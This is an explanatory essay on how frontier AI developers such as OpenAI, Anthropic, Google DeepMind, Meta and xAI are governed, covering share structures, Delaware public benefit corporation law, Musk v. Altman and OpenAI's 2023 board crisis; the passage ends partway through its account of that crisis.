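# Stated mission and operational control at frontier AI developers

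## Who can decide what at an AI company

Frontier AI developers are companies that train some of the most capable AI models of their time. The best known outside China are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Training such models costs billions of dollars, which the companies raise from investors and earn from customers. Several of them also say that they exist for the good of everyone. OpenAI's mission, according to its *Our structure*, is to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", where artificial general intelligence means AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its application to sell shares to the public, gives the company's public purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. Google DeepMind, the AI arm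 of Google and its parent company Alphabet, wants to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes this line alongside those of the other two companies.

Missions this broad leave a great deal open, and companies reword them. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, compared several years of OpenAI's tax filings (*In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*). In the filing for 2022, the company described its aim as AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The filing for 2024, which came out in November 2025, dropped both the word "safely" and the clause about financial return. Ebrahim takes this as a signal that profit now ranks above safety. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a tax form, since the newer wording had been in OpenAI's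 public charter since 2018 and the company still names safety as part of what the mission requires. Still, the newer filing no longer has a phrase about how the mission ranks against money.

How a company ranks its mission against commercial success matters because the two can conflict. Suppose that a week before a launch, tests on a new model give a worrying result that the testers cannot explain. Two more months of work might explain it, but a rival will release a comparable model in three weeks, and some customers will leave. The goal to "benefit humanity" does not settle whether to wait, so some person or group has to choose. Lévesque, a law professor writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, concludes that the leading companies settle such tensions in favor of financial interest, whatever their legal form. OpenAI holds that under its structure "mission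 and commercial success advance together", in which case the conflict should be rare. Both claims are about how people will use their powers, so they are hard to assess without knowing who has which power.

### The ordinary chain of control

In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect a board of directors, the board appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them, and the executives run the business. Shareholders also vote on a few large matters, such as a merger or a change to the corporate charter, but they do not give managers orders. If they dislike the result, they can sell their shares. The board typically meets a handful of times a year, approves the budget and the biggest deals, and leaves nearly everything else to the executives. In the launch example, the chief executive therefore decides unless the board steps in, and the shareholders can do little except replace the board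 afterwards.

Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for a stated beneficiary or purpose. In an ordinary corporation they owe it to the company and its shareholders, so a director who wants to delay the launch should be able to explain how delay ultimately serves the shareholders. This is often easy, since a disaster would also hurt the share price. OpenAI declares a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity in its charter, but that declaration does not by itself create a duty that someone can enforce in court.

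A nonprofit has no shareholders. Its directors must serve its stated purpose, may not take a share of its earnings, and typically choose their own successors. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with shareholders, but its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of others affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose stated in its charter. Anthropic is a PBC, and so is OpenAI Group, the for-profit company that builds and sells OpenAI's models. As Ebrahim points out, the board itself decides how to weigh these interests, so a PBC board might be within the law whether it delayed a launch or went ahead.

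Companies can also change whose votes elect the directors by issuing several classes of shares, each with its own rights. A supervoting share carries a much larger portion of the votes than of the company's value. xAI is now part of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, whose *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) provides for Class A shares with one vote each and Class B shares with ten. If a company has 100 shares, and its founder owns ten with ten votes each while the other 90 have one vote each, the founder holds a tenth of the company's value but 100 of the 190 votes, or about 53%.

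Anthropic did without the ratio. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the company's five classes of stock, one of which the public can buy. The seven co-founders' company holds the single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote however many other shares exist, but no claim on profits. Class N shares carry a full claim on profits but no vote, except where the law requires one. When it went public in November 2026, Anthropic sold about $26 billion of Class N shares to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia (Anthropic, 2026).

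Such arrangements are usually meant to insulate founders from outside shareholders. According to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, which relied on two unnamed people, the founders' extra votes were meant to help protect them from that pressure. At a company with a public mission, such votes protect founders whether they delay a launch for safety reasons or refuse to. Investors have mostly accepted the structure. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one share class, against about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Technology companies with several classes also beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years. The structure may not have caused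 this, since founders of the most sought-after companies are best placed to insist on it.

The size of a stake is a poor guide to control because votes need not be proportional to economic value. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit at the top of OpenAI's structure, appoints all of OpenAI Group's directors, and it would do so with a 5% stake or a 50% one. It held 26% after the restructuring of October 2025. Ebrahim reports the Foundation's power to appoint directors but infers from its stake that its board has given up nearly three-quarters of its control, which is legally wrong. The other 74% matters in a different way, because it belongs to investors and staff whose money and work the company needs.

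Companies cite their independent directors when they defend their governance. An independent director is not an executive of the company and has no business or family tie to it that would be likely to sway their judgment. When OpenAI restructured, it listed seven independent directors on the Foundation's board, plus OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Nasdaq, the US stock exchange, normally requires listed companies to have a majority of independent directors, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder or group has more than half of the votes for directors. Anthropic and SpaceX both describe themselves as controlled companies, and SpaceX stated before its listing that it intended to use exemptions. Because this kind of independence concerns employment and money, a fully independent director may still know only what the executives choose to report.

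### Formal and operational control

Formal control is the legal right to make or overturn a decision. Operational control is the ability to settle the decision in practice, through information, staff, money or position. The economists Aghion and Tirole call these formal and real authority, and in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) they model how different people can hold each. The first example they list is a board and its management.

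In the model a principal (here the board) has the right to decide, and an agent (here the management) looks into the options on its behalf. There are several possible projects, and at the outset they all look alike. At least one would be very bad for each side, so neither will pick blindly. Each side then spends effort on finding out what the projects would bring. The board succeeds with probability *E* and management with probability *e*, and whoever succeeds learns everything. What happens next depends on who has learned what:

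- If the board is informed, it chooses the project it likes best, whether or not management agrees.
- If only management is informed, it proposes its own favorite, and the board approves. The board's interests overlap with management's at least in part, so the proposal is a better bet than doing nothing.
- If neither is informed, nothing changes.

The probabilities of these outcomes are *E*, (1 − *E*)*e* and (1 − *E*)(1 − *e*). If a board learns enough to judge a decision 20% of the time, and managers do so 90% of the time, the board decides 20% of cases, management's proposal prevails in 72% (0.8 × 0.9), and nothing changes in the remaining 8%. The board keeps its legal right to overturn any of the proposals in that 72%, but it approves them because it does not know enough to do better. If the board is instead informed 60% of the time, with the same charter, share classes and people, it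 decides 60% of cases, management's proposal prevails in 36%, and nothing changes in 4%.

Aghion and Tirole observe that who has formal authority makes a difference only when both sides are informed, because otherwise the uninformed side goes along with the other. Using the same numbers, the first board and management are both informed in 0.2 × 0.9, or 18%, of cases. If the shareholders transferred the board's entire right of decision to management, the outcome could therefore change in at most 18% of cases. With the better-informed board, the figure is 54%.

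A board loses less by being uninformed when management's aims are closer to its own. Aghion and Tirole write α for the fraction of its best possible result that the board can expect when management gets its way. Ignoring the effort of becoming informed, the board can expect *E* + (1 − *E*)*e*α of that best result overall. If α is 0.5, the first board gets 56% and the second 78%. If α is 0.95, they get 88% and 94%, so the first board loses little by knowing less. For a board that is supposed to protect a mission, the "result" would have to include the mission as well as profit, and critics and companies disagree about how large α is.

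Assuming that managers are informed 90% of the time under both boards is a simplification that favors the well-informed board. In the model, managers investigate because they hope to get their own project through, and the more often the board decides for itself, the less that effort earns them. Their return on it is half as large under the well-informed board as under the ignorant one. If they respond by being informed only 70% of the time, the well-informed board decides 60% of cases, the managers decide 28%, and nothing is done in 12%, which is more than under the ignorant board. With α at 0.5, the board is still much better off for knowing more (74% against 56%). With α at 0.95, it is slightly worse off (87% against 88%), so a board with good reason to trust its managers can lose by monitoring them more closely.

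Managers also have some influence over how much the board finds out. Aghion and Tirole ask when an agent (here, the managers) would volunteer information that makes it easier for the principal (the board) to investigate for itself. Managers gain from helping if the board would otherwise have stayed ignorant and nothing would have happened, but they lose the chance to get their own preferred option approved. They gain on balance only if the fraction of their benefit they keep when the board chooses is larger than *e*, the probability that they are informed. Managers who are informed 90% of the time would have to keep more than 90% of their benefit. So the managers who know most, and want something different from the board, have the least reason to brief it. The calculation leaves out punishment, although a real board can dismiss an executive who withholds information if it finds out.

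Several ordinary conditions have the same effect. A board with too many matters to consider learns little about each. Urgency leaves no time to investigate, and Aghion and Tirole remark that directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have to approve it. Owners intervene less often when several of them must agree first. The board in the launch example is close to the worst case, because it has one week and a technical result that its own staff cannot explain.

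Most boards let managers act without prior approval and can reverse their decisions later, an arrangement that Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation. Because reversing a decision also harms the company, the board will tolerate any mistake that does less harm than the reversal would, and step in only for larger ones. Anyone who can make reversal more harmful, say by threatening to leave or to withdraw money, therefore gains operational control without acquiring any legal right.

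An uninformed board can still refuse to approve anything until management has ruled out the worst options. This works if one of the options would be worse for the board than doing nothing, and if management can produce evidence that outsiders can check. For example, a board that doesn't understand a new AI model can insist on test results that would exclude the worst outcomes. A safety framework, a developer's published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards, can serve this purpose. It also defines in advance what counts as a breach, which changes the effect of scrutiny. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with models of embezzlement or tax evasion, where everybody knows beforehand what the wrong action is and closer checking simply makes people behave better.

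All the percentages above are invented, and a real company has more than two parties. The model is most useful for working out what to ask about a particular board: how much its members know, when and from whom they learn it, and what they would lose by saying no.

### Who elects each board

Formal control determines who may appoint and remove the people who need the information. The OpenAI Foundation still says it controls OpenAI Group. It has the exclusive right to appoint directors, but Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that followed the restructuring, notes that its right to remove them is not exclusive. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, fills four of the seven board seats, according to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*, which draws on the final prospectus. The general shareholder vote fills the other three.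 The trust's majority may be less secure than this suggests, because Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

Google DeepMind and xAI are part of larger companies, Alphabet and SpaceX, so the relevant board is the parent's. Alphabet is a conventional for-profit corporation. Musk was to control more than 82% of SpaceX's voting shares at its listing in June 2026, according to AFP's *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has more than half of the company's votes with less than 15% of its shares. The table shows the position in early December 2026.

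| Developer | Board that counts | Who elects it | Whose votes weigh most |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Group | The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director | The Foundation's own board |
| Anthropic | Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven directors, shareholders three | The trustees for the four; the co-founders, with 50.1%, for the three |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | Alphabet's shareholders | Co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who hold most of the ten-vote shares |
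| Meta | Meta | Meta's shareholders | Zuckerberg |
| xAI | SpaceX | Holders of ten-vote shares elect a majority, all voting shareholders the rest | Musk, in both votes |

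## What a public mission legally requires, and who can enforce it

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Any legal obligations their missions place on directors come mainly from one short subchapter of the Delaware Code, *Public Benefit Corporations*. The OpenAI Foundation, which sits above OpenAI Group, is a charity whose directors have stricter duties, and a different authority enforces them.

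### The duty to balance

A company becomes a PBC by naming at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation (also called its charter), the founding document it files with the state. Section 362 defines a public benefit as a positive effect, or a reduction of negative effects, on people, communities or interests other than the shareholders in their role as shareholders. The effect can be artistic, medical, technological or of another kind, and there is no minimum size. The requirement that the benefit be specific can't be very demanding either, if the long-term benefit of humanity meets it.

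Section 365 requires directors to balance that benefit against the interests of shareholders and of people whom the company affects, but does not rank or weight the three. Directors meet this duty if their decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

The board that has a week to decide on a launch after an unexplained test result can meet the standard whether it launches or waits two months, as long as the directors question the testers and hear the consequences of a delay. They would risk failing it if they never asked about the result, or if one of them had a stake in a customer that was waiting for the model. Owning shares in the company itself does not by itself create a conflict. The directors also don't need to investigate for themselves, because Delaware law allows them to rely in good faith on reports from the company's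 officers. Managers still know more than the board and have some choice about what to pass on, so most of Aghion and Tirole's problem remains.

Directors of ordinary companies get similar deference in everyday decisions, since almost any cautious choice can pass as good for shareholders in the long run. PBC status probably matters most when somebody wants to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at UC Berkeley, uses Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example in an Associated Press story, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (ABC News, 2026). Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by Twitter's advisers that, in Gadinis's view, the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong person to police a public forum. A public benefit charter is an attempt to avoid putting directors in that position.

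Section 366 requires little reporting. At least once every two years, a PBC must give its shareholders a statement about how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of those it affects. The statement must contain the board's objectives, the standards it has adopted for measuring progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success. The board therefore assesses the company against standards it chose itself. A company's charter or bylaws may require it to report more often, publish the statement or use an outside certifier, but section 366 does not. OpenAI has promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware that it will report publicly every year, but it still chooses the metrics.

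### Who may sue, and what they could win

Only shareholders can ask a court to hold the directors to the mission. Under section 365, a person's interest in the public benefit, or in anything else the company's conduct affects, does not give the directors a duty to that person. Someone harmed by a model may still have a claim under other law, such as product liability. Section 367 requires the shareholders who sue to own, together, at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares on the day they sue. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the minimum is either 2% or shares with a market value of $2 million, whichever is less.

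The two thresholds differ greatly for companies of this size. Suppose a company is worth $965 billion and has a single class of shares. While it is private, plaintiffs need to own 2% of it, or $19.3 billion of stock. Once it lists, they need only $2 million of stock, about 0.0002% of the company. Two hundred people with $10,000 of stock each could meet that threshold together. The $2 million threshold applies to every listed company worth more than $100 million, the value at which the two thresholds are equal.

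Anthropic crossed this line when it listed in November 2026. The section's threshold is based on shares and their market value, not votes, so even holders of non-voting stock appear to be able to qualify. While OpenAI Group stays private, only a few very large shareholders could sue. The Foundation appoints the directors, so it would have little need to sue them. Microsoft, which held 27% after the restructuring, is a commercial partner and might sue for reasons that have little to do with the mission.

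Delaware has also extended the threshold to more kinds of suits. The older text, in the Delaware Code's *§ 367 Derivative suits* (2019), gave shareholders above the minimum the right to bring a derivative suit, meaning one on the company's behalf, and did not mention other kinds. The present text bars "any individual, derivative or any other type of action" by plaintiffs below the minimum. Derivative plaintiffs must also generally have owned shares when the disputed decision took place, so an activist can't buy stock after a reckless launch to sue over it. They must also ask the board to act first, or explain why asking would be futile.

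A plaintiff who won such a suit would probably get a court order but no money. The subchapter lists no remedies, so the court would rely on its general powers. It could declare that the board had failed to balance the three interests, order the board to reconsider, or block a transaction. Damages are unlikely for two reasons. First, Delaware companies may excuse their directors from paying damages for careless decisions, though not for disloyal or bad-faith ones, and section 365 lets them excuse a failure to balance unless the director had a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. Second, damages in a derivative suit go to the company, and a board that neglected the public in favor of profit has usually made the company richer, so it has no loss to recover.

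Shareholders are also an odd group to entrust with the public interest. A shareholder who sues because the board cared too much about profit is acting against their own financial interest. Some would still sue, such as advocacy groups that buy stock for the purpose. The duty also covers shareholders' financial interests, so an investor can equally sue a board for sacrificing too much profit. The threshold and the deference protect directors from both complaints.

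### The charity's stricter duty

A charity's directors have no shareholders to balance against the mission. If they use the charity's assets for anything but its stated purpose, a court can remove them, recover the assets or stop a transaction. Bringing the case falls to the state attorney general, since a donor who has made an outright gift usually has no right to sue. The Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law, 2025–2026* (2026), an annual review from New York University's law school, describes attorneys general as the principal regulators of nonprofits.

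The duty is therefore much stronger than a PBC's, but its enforcement depends on an elected or appointed official with limited staff and many other responsibilities. The Grunin Center suspects that OpenAI attracted scrutiny because of its size and visibility, and that a smaller organization could drift from its mission without anyone intervening. It also expects attorneys general to become more active as PBCs such as Anthropic grow, but they seem unlikely to do so in enforcing the mission. California and Delaware had leverage over OpenAI's restructuring because a charity controlled the business and the charity's assets were at stake. No charity controls Anthropic, so an attorney general can still pursue it for, say, deceiving consumers, but has no comparable power to supervise how it serves its purpose.

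### Musk v. Altman

Musk, a donor, made the most ambitious attempt to enforce OpenAI's original mission in court. He co-founded OpenAI in 2015, gave it about $38 million and left its board in 2018. He sued in California state court in February 2024, withdrew the case, and filed a new one in federal court that August against OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring before a trial. She later dismissed several of his claims, and Musk dropped his fraud claims two days before the trial began, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*.

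Two claims remained. The more important was breach of charitable trust, which Musk used to get around the rule that donors can't normally sue. A charitable trust exists when someone holds property for a stated charitable purpose. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) explains that the court had to decide whether Musk's exchanges with Altman and Brockman around OpenAI's founding had created such a trust and, if so, whether the two had broken it by restructuring so that the nonprofit's board no longer had sole control of the for-profit arm. The other claim, unjust enrichment, was that Altman and Brockman had profited personally as OpenAI became a commercial business. Musk also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach of trust.

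The remedies he sought went far beyond anything that a suit under the PBC statute could plausibly deliver. The Grunin Center lists five from his filing of April 7, 2026:

- an order that the nonprofit and any for-profit successor honor the original charter commitments;
- the removal of Altman from the nonprofit's board, and of Altman and Brockman as officers of the for-profit;
- the transfer to the charity of the equity and other benefits that the two had gained personally;
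- the surrender of all gains from the for-profit conversion;
- the reversal of the restructuring itself.

Reports put the money at stake at $134 billion (AI Law Wiki) or $150 billion (Goldman). Musk said he wanted none of it for himself.

The trial opened in Oakland, California, on April 27, 2026. The nine jurors were advisory, so Judge Gonzalez Rogers would make the final decision. On May 18, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, the jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding the same day and dismissed both claims, along with the one against Microsoft. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding and that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot".

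A statute of limitations is a deadline for suing. The AI Report's *Elon Musk Loses Lawsuit Against OpenAI on Statute of Limitations*, which credits MIT Technology Review, puts the deadline at three years for the trust claim and two for unjust enrichment. Counting back from August 2024 gives cut-off dates of August 2021 and August 2022. The American Bazaar reports that OpenAI argued any harm to Musk had happened before 2021. OpenAI had created its for-profit arm and taken Microsoft's money in 2019.

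Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* (2026) quotes his complaint that the court had decided only "a calendar technicality". An appeal would be difficult because appeals courts rarely overturn a trial court's findings of fact, and the judge pointed out that it is a question of fact when Musk should have known about the alleged breach.

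He is right that nobody ruled on the merits, but the verdict doesn't support his claim that "the only question is WHEN they did it". A finding that a claim is too late is compatible with a serious breach in 2019, a minor one, or none at all. The court did not decide whether a trust ever existed, what its terms were, or whether anyone broke them. The result is therefore not proof that OpenAI kept its promises or that it escaped on a technicality. Goldman quotes a colleague who wrote during the trial that most legal analysts thought Musk's case was weak.

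The public record contains mixed evidence on the merits, but no finding on what it shows. Brockman's handwritten diary entries appeared to hint at long-standing plans for a for-profit company, according to the Grunin Center. But Musk himself had proposed in early 2018 to take control of OpenAI, either through a majority stake in a for-profit or by folding it into Tesla. He had since founded a competitor and bid $97.4 billion for OpenAI. Witnesses also disputed Altman's candor in the period before the board dismissed him in 2023.

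Even a ruling on the merits would not have required the court to decide whether OpenAI's products benefit humanity. The case was about promises on legal structure and private gain, and the judge excluded arguments about AI's danger to human survival. The court could have found that OpenAI broke a promise to remain a nonprofit, or that no such promise existed, however beneficial or harmful its products were.

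Musk's delay does not bind the attorneys general, who were not parties to the case. California gives its attorney general ten years to bring a charitable trust claim. That office declined to join Musk's suit in April 2025, and in October both states agreed to let the restructuring proceed on conditions. The officials with the clearest right to enforce the mission chose to negotiate. That may have been sensible, but it means no court has examined the central question at their request either.

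### Which wording counts

If a court ever reaches the merits, it will need to know what OpenAI's mission was, and OpenAI has described it in several ways. The passage Lévesque quotes from its 2016 application for tax exemption gives the goal as developing AI in whatever way was "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", and does not include the word "safely".

The word was a later addition, so its disappearance from the tax filing for 2024 looks less dramatic, and OpenAI's defense is that safety remains part of the mission. The more interesting change is the loss of the phrase about being unconstrained by financial return. That phrase would poorly describe OpenAI Group, the company that does the work, because its directors now have a legal duty to consider financial returns. But the filing belongs to the Foundation, which remains a charity and which the phrase would still describe fairly.

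Neither deletion changed anyone's legal duties. A tax filing describes an organization to the authorities, and a court might use it as evidence of how the organization understood its purpose. A PBC is bound by the purpose in its certificate of incorporation. OpenAI cannot change that purpose quietly, because the Foundation must give both attorneys general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in OpenAI Group's mission.

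### Room to act, or an obligation to

Lawyers disagree about whether these rules make directors too free to pursue the mission or too free to ignore it. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, worries that directors are too free to pursue it. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Put Prophets Before Profits*, Fried (2026) writes that the directors who control the two companies may own little or no equity and do not answer to investors, and that their missions "allow—or require" them to sacrifice profits. Fried's one precedent is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted independent directors whom it could not remove, who chose their own successors, and who could protect the brand's "social mission" regardless of the cost to Unilever. Fried calls the experiment a spectacular failure and doubts that directors with similar power at OpenAI and Anthropic will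 do much to benefit humanity.

"Allow" is much easier to defend than "require", since section 365 protects a board whether it turns down a profitable launch or goes ahead.

Lévesque worries about the second kind of freedom, and tests it by comparing Google, a conventional corporation, with OpenAI and Anthropic. If legal form had much effect on behavior, Google should behave differently from the other two. Lévesque finds that it does not, because the cost of building AI puts all three under financial pressure. In *Coming Soon* (2026), a summary of the findings, Lévesque makes the slightly narrower claim that structure "alone" does not force a company to live up to its mission.

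Three companies that compete for the same customers, staff and capital are likely to behave alike under almost any legal form, so their similar conduct doesn't show that form has no effect. They also don't always behave alike. In February 2026 the Pentagon offered Anthropic and OpenAI similar contracts. Anthropic refused because it wanted stronger protections against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government designated it a supply chain risk. OpenAI signed, and says its contract has stronger safeguards than the one Anthropic was negotiating. The Grunin Center concludes that the benefit corporation form did not constrain the companies, since two with the same form made opposite choices. I would add only that the form did not prevent Anthropic from refusing.

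It is also unclear how much the refusal hurt Anthropic's business. The company lost a government customer, but Claude became the most downloaded AI app within days, while ChatGPT uninstalls on Apple's App Store rose by 295%.

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". She gave the example of competition from open Chinese models that will answer almost anything, which could tempt American companies to loosen their safeguards. A board that did so would face little legal risk under section 365. It could argue that customers would otherwise move to a less careful developer, and that the public was better off if they stayed. That argument might be right, but a court would not have to decide. Public benefit is also much harder to measure than profit, and the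 companies have wide leeway in how they measure it, according to the same ABC News story. The few listed PBCs, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller and offer little guidance.

Lévesque expects going public to weaken a company's incentive to put mission above profit, but also to open new routes for shareholder activism and add duties under securities law. One such route is the lower threshold for suing, which drops from billions of dollars to $2 million. Securities law may prove more useful, because it lets investors sue over false or misleading statements without showing that the board struck the wrong balance between mission and profit. It works best on specific claims. If a company falsely tells investors that it runs a particular test before every release, they can prove that the statement is false. Courts tend to dismiss broad aspirations,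 such as "benefit humanity", as talk that no reasonable investor would rely on.

In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, law professors Fan and Nguyen (2025) compare OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI with the usual startup, in which venture capital firms take preferred shares and board seats and the board answers to them. They ask whether companies that write public goals into their structure end up neglecting ordinary good governance, and they describe the resulting arrangements as "conflict-laden". Rather than rely on each company's own design, they propose amending corporate law to require AI startups to have a board-level committee on AI safety.

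Such a committee would fill a gap in the PBC statute by giving some directors the specific job of finding out about worrying test results, which would make it harder for the board to claim afterwards that nobody had told it. A legal requirement would also remain if the founders changed their minds, whereas a voluntary committee might not. But unless the amendment also changed sections 365 and 367, the full board could hear the committee's objections, launch anyway and still meet its legal duty, and only shareholders could sue.

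## The dismissal and return of OpenAI's chief executive in 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on Friday, November 17, 2023. By the following Wednesday Altman had been reinstated, and three of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal had agreed to leave. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, so these five days are the best test so far of how much power formal control gives the board of a frontier AI developer when the staff, investors and main business partner all oppose its decision.

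### The structure from 2015 to 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. By 2019 its leaders expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff. OpenAI explained that they knew of no legal structure that would let them raise that much and still serve the mission, so they set up a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP, under the nonprofit. Not For Private Gain notes that investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed limit, and that anything above it would belong to the nonprofit.

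Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, and The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* puts the cap on Microsoft's returns at 100 times that, or $100 billion. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, wrote in an internal email that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies, and doubted that it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". GeekWire found the email among more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

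The nonprofit's board controlled OpenAI and alone could dismiss its chief executive, and investors had no say in who sat on it. According to *Non-profit motives*, a press article written just after the crisis, a majority of directors could add or remove members, the directors answered only to themselves, and their task was to represent the interests of "humanity" rather than the company's backers. The independent directors held no equity in OpenAI.

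Microsoft could block some major decisions. According to an OpenAI memo from June 2019 that GeekWire found in the filings, "Major Decisions" needed the approval of investors who had contributed a majority of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85%. These decisions included changes to the company's structure and any merger or dissolution. The choice of chief executive is not among those GeekWire lists, and Microsoft had no seat on the board.

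In November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. The independent directors were not a majority, so they could not remove Altman without Sutskever.

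Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* of October 2025, he agreed under oath that he had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several directors left in quick succession. The new majority was fragile, because its four votes would have fallen to three if an ally of Altman's had replaced either Toner or D'Angelo. Toner had published an article in October 2023 that, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic, and he had at one point supported asking her to leave. According to WIRED's *‘I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me’*, Brockman also wanted Toner off the board, and had supported removing D'Angelo, or at least excluding him from some matters, because Quora had launched a rival chatbot.

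The board also knew little about the company it controlled. Toner and McCauley testified in depositions that they learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from screenshots on social media. McCauley called this "extremely concerning". Toner was less surprised because she had become "used to the board not being very informed". According to GeekWire's summary, Altman responded that ChatGPT was a "research preview" of existing technology and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months, but he acknowledged that he probably hadn't emailed the directors about the release.

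### The five days

The board told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, on Thursday evening that she would be interim chief executive. It told Altman of his dismissal at noon Pacific time on Friday and published its announcement immediately. Murati had warned Microsoft 10 to 15 minutes before Altman was told.

OpenAI (2023) announced that, after "a deliberative review process", the board had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered it in doing its job. The public explanation was one sentence long and included no examples. The directors also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay as president. He resigned within hours, as did Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and several other researchers.

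On Saturday, Microsoft's lawyers drew up papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., which could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. They were ready to file the papers on Monday morning. Also on Saturday, by Sutskever's account, Toner told the board that she had been in contact with Anthropic about a merger that would put Anthropic in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever did not know which side had approached the other. The directors held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Sutskever opposed the merger and said the other directors were "a lot more supportive", but practical obstacles that he could not name soon ended the proposal. One may well have been the need for Microsoft's consent, if its 2019 right to block a merger still applied.

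On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. That night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (Nadella, 2023) that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would join Microsoft to lead a new research team. He also promised to keep working with OpenAI under Shear, so Microsoft would have a stake in both OpenAI and the new team.

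By Monday, nearly 670 of about 700 employees had signed a letter to the board, which Fan and Nguyen quote. They threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and Brockman and then resigned, and wrote that Microsoft had assured them of "positions for all OpenAI employees". They also wrote that the directors lacked the competence to oversee the company. Murati signed the letter, as did Sutskever, who had helped bring about the dismissal three days earlier.

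The letter arrived while insiders were waiting to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. That day, Jones (2023) wrote in *Satya Nadella added $63 billion in market value for Microsoft* that the company looked like "an empty shell", which would not be worth that much.

Tuesday's negotiations were about who would sit on the next board. Altman, not yet back at OpenAI, discussed candidates by text message with Nadella and two other Microsoft executives. GeekWire's *‘Strong, strong no’* reports the names from an unredacted copy of the messages. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, emphatically rejected Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Nadella objected to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. Nadella testified that he opposed both because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He proposed Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former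 head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board the following March.

OpenAI announced the settlement late that night. Altman returned as chief executive and Brockman as president, both without board seats. Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, became chair of a board that also included Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, the only director to keep his seat. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board. Altman also accepted an independent review of the events, which Taylor and Summers later oversaw.

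### How the staff and Microsoft overcame a legal right

The board had four members after it removed Altman and Brockman. The other three were still a majority after Sutskever changed sides, and nobody could dismiss them. They gave way because holding out had become so damaging to the mission they were supposed to protect.

The employees had leverage because they could leave together. An engineer who resigns alone gives up a salary and unvested shares (shares not yet earned through time worked) and leaves the company much as it was. If nearly everyone moves to the same new employer, those who stay are worse off, because their shares are in a company that can no longer build anything. The letter showed each employee how many colleagues were willing to go. California law also voids most agreements not to join a competitor, so OpenAI could not use a contract to stop them from joining one.

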